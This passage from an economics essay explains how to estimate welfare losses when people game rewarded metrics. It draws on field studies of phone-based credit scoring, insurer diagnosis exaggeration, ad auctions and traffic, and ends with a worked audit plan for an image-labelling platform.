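| Best outcome | 90% | 90% | 900 |
| Equilibrium | 92% | 20% | 884 |

Measured by total correct diagnoses, the price of anarchy is 900/884, or 1.02. But for patients with rare illnesses, correct diagnoses fall from 45 to 10, a ratio of 4.5. The geometric mean of the two groups' success rates, which gives each group equal weight, falls by a factor of 2.1.

The total can also hide a loss by changing the benchmark. If the hospitals could instead reach 96 per cent accuracy on common illnesses and zero on rare ones, they would make 912 correct diagnoses. That would become the optimum, and if the hospitals settled there, the price of anarchy would be exactly 1.

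Adding up welfare also assumes that one person's unit is worth the same as another's. Correct diagnoses are easy to count, but utilities often have no common unit, because a person's choices are the same whether an analyst writes their utilities as 1 and 2 or as 3 and 6. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives an example in which tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but raises the ratio from 3/2 to 13/8.

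Their figures fit a game in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. The equilibrium is for both to defect, so the ratio is 6/4. If a change of units triples the first player's payoffs, the equilibrium is worth 6 + 2 = 8. But the highest total is now 12 + 1 = 13, which the players reach when the first defects and the second cooperates, rather than when both cooperate.

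Multiplying the players' gains avoids this, because tripling one player's gains triples both the top and the bottom of the ratio. The product gives 9/4 in both versions. That figure combines a factor of 3/2 for each player, so it doesn't mean a larger loss than a ratio of 3/2 for the sum. But the product requires everyone to gain something, so it can't give a finite ratio for the travel enthusiasts, who got nothing.

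Using a sum instead of a product can reverse which policy is preferred. Shilov, He and colleagues compare a toll of 4 with no toll for two travellers, one who cares more about time and one who cares more about money.

| Measure of welfare | Ratio without the toll | Ratio with the toll |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| Product of gains | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| Gain of the worse-off traveller | 1.143 | 1.143 |

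A planner who adds up the gains would reject the toll, one who multiplies them would introduce it, and one who looks only at the worse-off traveller would see no difference. The Zurich study covered 14,178 trips by business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers. Raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs per kilometre made traffic substantially more efficient as measured by the sum of the gains, but no toll in the tested range did better than no toll for the worst-off group.

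Even these comparisons can mislead, because the travellers' costs include the toll. A toll therefore changes the best possible outcome as well as the equilibrium, and the ratio can improve because the best outcome has become worse.

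## Estimating the loss in a system in use

A worst-case limit doesn't show how much welfare a running system is losing. The limit of 2 for valid utility games covers every game in the class, including constructed cases that resemble no real platform, so a system in that class could be losing anywhere from none to half of its possible welfare. Estimating the loss in one system requires several kinds of data, most of them only partly observable.

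| What the estimate needs | What an operator can observe | What still needs a model |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of welfare other than the rewarded metric | Expert checks, hidden tests or follow-up surveys on a random sample | What a correct answer or a satisfied user is worth |
| Participants' costs and options | How they respond when rewards change | The shape of their costs, and actions nobody has tried |
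| Evidence that behaviour is near equilibrium | Whether behaviour has stopped changing, and what other actions would have paid | What those other actions would have cost |
| The best possible welfare | Welfare under alternatives the operator has tried | Anything better than those |

Random checks can supply the first item, if the operator will pay for them. Even when they tested partial audits, Kim and colleagues assumed that the auditor knew how well an honest system would do. Costs are harder to obtain, because participants bear them in private.

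### Measuring what gaming costs people

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, estimated these costs in a field experiment by changing what they paid people for. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install an app modelled on those of digital lenders, which base the size of a loan on how the applicant uses their phone. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead paid people according to how closely their phone use resembled that of, say, a high earner.

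In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment, which showed their normal phone use. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by x actions a week costs a person cx²/2, the same quadratic form as in the two-effort example. Someone who earns β per action then changes the behaviour by β/c, so the researchers could estimate c from the size of the change.

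| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

The researchers then compared two kinds of payment rule. The ordinary rules came from LASSO, a standard method that fits a linear formula and drops weak predictors. The manipulation-resistant rules used the estimated costs to choose weights that would still predict well after people responded to them. The ordinary rule for predicting income rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts and penalised outgoing texts. The resistant rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by about three quarters, gave no weight to incoming texts, and put some weight on evening texts,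 which are harder to manipulate.

In the last stage, the app randomly assigned people a rule and a characteristic to imitate, and showed the formula to only some of them. The table gives the typical gap between what a rule paid and what it would have paid if the characteristic had been known, across all the characteristics tested.

| | Ordinary rule | Resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
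| Formula disclosed, as the cost model predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Formula disclosed, as measured | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the formula was disclosed, the resistant rules' error was 11 per cent lower than the ordinary rules' error, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, it was 5 per cent lower, which could be due to chance. Disclosing the ordinary rules raised their error by 23 per cent. Replacing them with disclosed resistant rules would have limited the increase to 9.3 per cent.

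The 11 per cent may overstate the usual gain. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the researchers chose characteristics partly because the two rules for them differed, which favours cases where manipulation matters.

The second row of the table shows that estimating losses from a model alone can be unreliable. The cost model correctly predicted which rule would do better, and its prediction for the resistant rule was close. But it predicted that disclosure would more than double the ordinary rule's error, an increase about five times as large as the one found in the experiment.

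Prediction error also doesn't measure welfare. If everybody inflated a behaviour by the same amount, the rule could subtract a constant and predict as well as before, even though everybody would have wasted effort. An earlier version of the study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), lets the designer count this effort as a loss. Giving the effort more weight typically moves the rule further towards behaviours that are hard to manipulate.

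The estimated costs imply that a typical person facing the disclosed income rule would have put only about 3 cents' worth of effort a week into gaming, compared with an average payment of $3.34. Phone use predicted income poorly, so the rule paid less than a cent per action and gave people little reason to game. A lender whose formula paid more per action would cause much more waste, since the cost of gaming rises with the square of the payment per action.

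Cheaper ways to estimate the costs of gaming are less reliable. The researchers asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses correlated only weakly (0.30) with the experimental estimates and generally underestimated the cost of gaming. Some behaviours have a market price. The earlier version quotes web-forum prices of $6 for 1,000 Instagram likes and $25 for 1,000 retweets.

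A platform that already rewards a metric never sees how participants would behave without the reward. The appendix shows how to estimate this natural behaviour and the costs together, but the platform still has to vary the reward for each behaviour at random, because logs from a single fixed rule aren't enough.

### Finding the participants who game most

An operator with a limited number of audits also has to decide where to use them. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to rank participants by how strongly they game. In its main example, the US government pays private health insurers more for customers with more diagnoses, so insurers gain by reporting illnesses their customers don't have. The paper puts the cost to taxpayers at more than $12 billion a year, but this is a transfer to insurers, and the welfare loss could be much smaller.

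The rate at which an insurer reports an illness is a poor guide to gaming. For example, one insurer might report diabetes in 10 per cent of its customers when 5 per cent have it, while another reports about 14 per cent when 12 per cent have it. The second insurer reports more diabetes but exaggerates less. Chang and colleagues give each participant a deterrence parameter, which scales its cost of exaggerating and is 10 for the first insurer and 30 for the second. Without the true rates, an analyst can infer only that the parameters are at least 5 and at least 3.7, and ranking the insurers by these lower bounds would put them in the wrong order.

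The way around this is to compare what both insurers would report for the same people. If the first would report more diabetes among them, it has the lower deterrence parameter, even though nobody knows how many of them are ill. Since each person has only one insurer, the method has to estimate what the other would have reported, and this requires strong assumptions:

- All insurers face the same payment rule and the same underlying cost of exaggerating, apart from the deterrence parameter.
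- The records include everything that affects both a person's choice of insurer and their chance of a diagnosis.
- People of every recorded type could have ended up with any of the insurers.
- Any difference that remains is gaming.

The last assumption is the most troubling, because an insurer that is better at finding real diabetes would look like one that invents it.

In simulated data that met the assumptions, 20 participants served very different populations. Seven audits guided by the best version of the method found, on average, 86 per cent of the five worst offenders, compared with 52 per cent for a method that looks for outliers. The best version had no advantage when the populations were alike.

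The test on real data is much weaker. Claims from private insurers aren't widely available, so Chang and colleagues used records of 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and treated each state as a participant. They ranked the states by apparent exaggeration of diabetes and compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. The highest positive correlation (0.29, p = 0.036) was with the share of outpatient physical and speech therapy providers run for profit. With 104 comparisons, about five would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The correlation fits the suspicion that profit encourages exaggeration, but no audit confirmed that the states at the top of the ranking exaggerate more.

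A ranking also doesn't measure the loss. The participant at the top might game only slightly more than the one at the bottom, and both might do little harm.

### Ratios from auctions and traffic

Researchers have gone further with advertising auctions, where they can bound the price of anarchy from data without knowing what a click is worth to each advertiser. In a generalised second-price auction, advertisers bid an amount per click for places on a search results page, and each pays roughly the next-highest bid. Welfare is the total value of the clicks to the advertisers.

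*Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (2012) proves worst-case limits on the price of anarchy in this auction. It is at most 1.282 if advertisers know each other's values and settle on fixed bids, 2.310 if their values are fixed and they learn with low regret, and 2.927 if they have private information. The last limit guarantees only 34 per cent of the maximum possible welfare, and it has to hold for every set of advertisers.

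Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Efficiency Guarantees from Data*, instead derive a limit from the bids in a particular auction. The reasoning has four steps:

1. An advertiser values a click at v and ends up with a surplus of u, its value minus its payment. If it could have won z clicks with a bid below v − u/z, it would have gained by doing so. Winning z clicks must therefore have required at least that bid.
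2. The platform can work out the bid needed for any number of clicks by replaying its logged auctions. For each advertiser, it adds up these bids click by click, up to the number the advertiser would get in the best allocation. The sum over all advertisers is T. Since the platform doesn't know the best allocation, it uses the one that makes T largest.
3. If advertisers had missed out on a lot of value, step 1 implies that T would be large. With μ defined as T divided by the platform's revenue, the advertisers' surplus plus that revenue is at least (1 − e^(−μ))/μ times optimal welfare.
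4. Surplus plus revenue equals welfare, because the platform receives whatever the advertisers pay. The price of anarchy is therefore at most μ/(1 − e^(−μ)).

The limit is 1.27 when μ is 0.5, 1.58 when μ is 1 and 2.31 when μ is 2. Hoy and colleagues estimated μ for eleven search phrases on Microsoft's BingAds, using a week of auctions for each. The resulting limits guarantee significantly more of the possible welfare than the general proof does.

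These figures are still limits. They cover every set of values that fits the data, so the actual loss could be smaller. They also depend on step 1. If advertisers were bidding badly, the limit would have to allow for what they could have gained by bidding better.

The loss is easier to observe in traffic research because it is mostly time. A researcher can compare how long a commuter's journey took with how long other routes would have taken, which also shows whether commuters are close to equilibrium. Travel times on empty roads give a simple upper bound on the ratio. If commuters take 33 minutes on average and the same journeys would take 30 minutes with no other traffic, no routing plan could save more than 3 minutes, so the ratio is at most 1.1. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras used data on commuters to estimate an upper bound for Singapore of between 1.11 and 1.22, which means that better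 routing there could save at most 10 to 18 per cent of travel time.

### What a platform would have to log

A platform that rewards a metric could record much of the same information:

- every submission, with its score, its payment and the version of the reward rule in force
- enough data to recalculate a participant's pay if that participant alone had acted differently, including everybody else's scores
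- independent checks on a random sample of the work
- small random changes in the reward, and how participants responded
- who joined and who left.

With the first two items, an operator could replay its reward rule as Hoy and colleagues replayed auctions. But their limit would not apply, because of step 4. An advertiser's bid becomes the platform's revenue, while the effort a participant spends on gaming benefits nobody. The operator therefore has to measure welfare directly and find some way to bound participants' effort.

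### An audit plan for a labelling platform

An operator can find a lower bound on its loss without knowing the optimum, because the optimum is at least as good as any outcome participants can reach. If a different reward rule leads to higher welfare, the loss under the current rule is at least the difference.

Suppose a platform employs 1,000 people to label images and pays them 10 cents for each label that an automatic checker accepts. A correct label is worth 20 cents to the platform's customers and a wrong one is worth nothing. The operator suspects that some labelers have learned what the checker accepts and barely look at the images. (All the numbers are invented.) It proceeds as follows:

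1. It randomly assigns half of the labelers to a trial rule. Experts check one in 20 of their labels, chosen at random after submission, and the labeler earns $2.40 for each checked label that is correct. That averages 12 cents per correct label. The checker's verdict no longer affects pay.
2. It waits until weekly output and accuracy in both groups have stopped changing.
3. Experts grade a random sample of labels from both groups without knowing which group a label came from. For labelers on the current rule, the grades don't affect pay.

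The results per labeler per week are these:

| | Current rule | Trial rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labels submitted | 1,000 | 900 |
| Labels accepted by the checker (the metric) | 950 | 860 |
| Correct labels, estimated from the sample | 700 | 800 |
| Value of correct labels | $140 | $160 |
| Pay | $95 | $96 |

The metric fell by 9 per cent, so an operator who watched only the metric would have abandoned the trial.

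The labels are worth $20 more under the trial rule, but they may also take more effort, which the operator can't see. The operator can use pay to estimate the most that effort could have cost. Under the trial rule, a labeler who kept working the old way would have earned 700 × 12 cents, or $84. Labelers chose to work differently and earned $96, so the extra effort can't have cost them more than $12. Welfare therefore rose by at least $20 − $12 = $8, or 8 cents for each extra correct label.

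The operator should also allow for sampling error. If the data are consistent with as few as 80 extra correct labels, the current rule loses at least $6.40 per labeler per week, or $6,400 across the platform. The trial rule's 45 expert checks cost $4.50 at 10 cents each, so switching to it would gain at least $1.90 per labeler.

This calculation works only because the trial rule pays less than a correct label is worth. At 20 cents per correct label, the limit on extra effort would equal the increase in value, so the guaranteed gain would be zero. The operator could get a tighter limit by trying several rates at random and estimating the labelers' costs, as the Kenya researchers did.

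To turn the loss into a ratio, the operator needs the current level of welfare, which is $140 minus the labelers' unknown costs. If those costs were zero, the ratio of optimal to current welfare would be at least 146.4/140, or 1.05. If they equaled the $95 that labelers earn, it would be at least 51.4/45, or 1.14. Because the costs are unknown, the operator can safely claim only that the ratio is at least 1.05. This is also a lower limit on the price of anarchy if labelers are already doing what is best for them under the current rule, since welfare in the worst equilibrium can't be higher than in the current one. The dollar loss is more useful for most decisions because it doesn't depend on where the operator sets the zero point for welfare.

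The operator could use a ranking like that of Chang and colleagues to choose labelers for extra checks, but should leave those checks out of the estimate. A sample of suspected labelers would make the average label look worse than it is.

The plan does not measure the total loss. A better rule might recover far more than $6.40, and the current rule could still cause a loss even if a trial found no improvement. The plan also does not separate the effects of gaming from those of weak incentives, because the trial rule both removes the reward for fooling the checker and adds one for accuracy. The number of wrong labels accepted per labeler fell from at least 250 to at least 60, but some of the original 250 may have been honest mistakes by people in a hurry.

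The limit on effort assumes that labelers understand the trial rule and choose what is best for them under it. If some worked harder than the pay justified, their extra effort could have cost more than $12. The value of 20 cents per label is also an assumption, and it could hide a loss if the images labelers now get wrong are the rare ones that matter most to a customer. A trial of a few months can't show who would join or leave if the rule became permanent, or whether labelers would eventually learn to please the experts as they had learned to please the checker.
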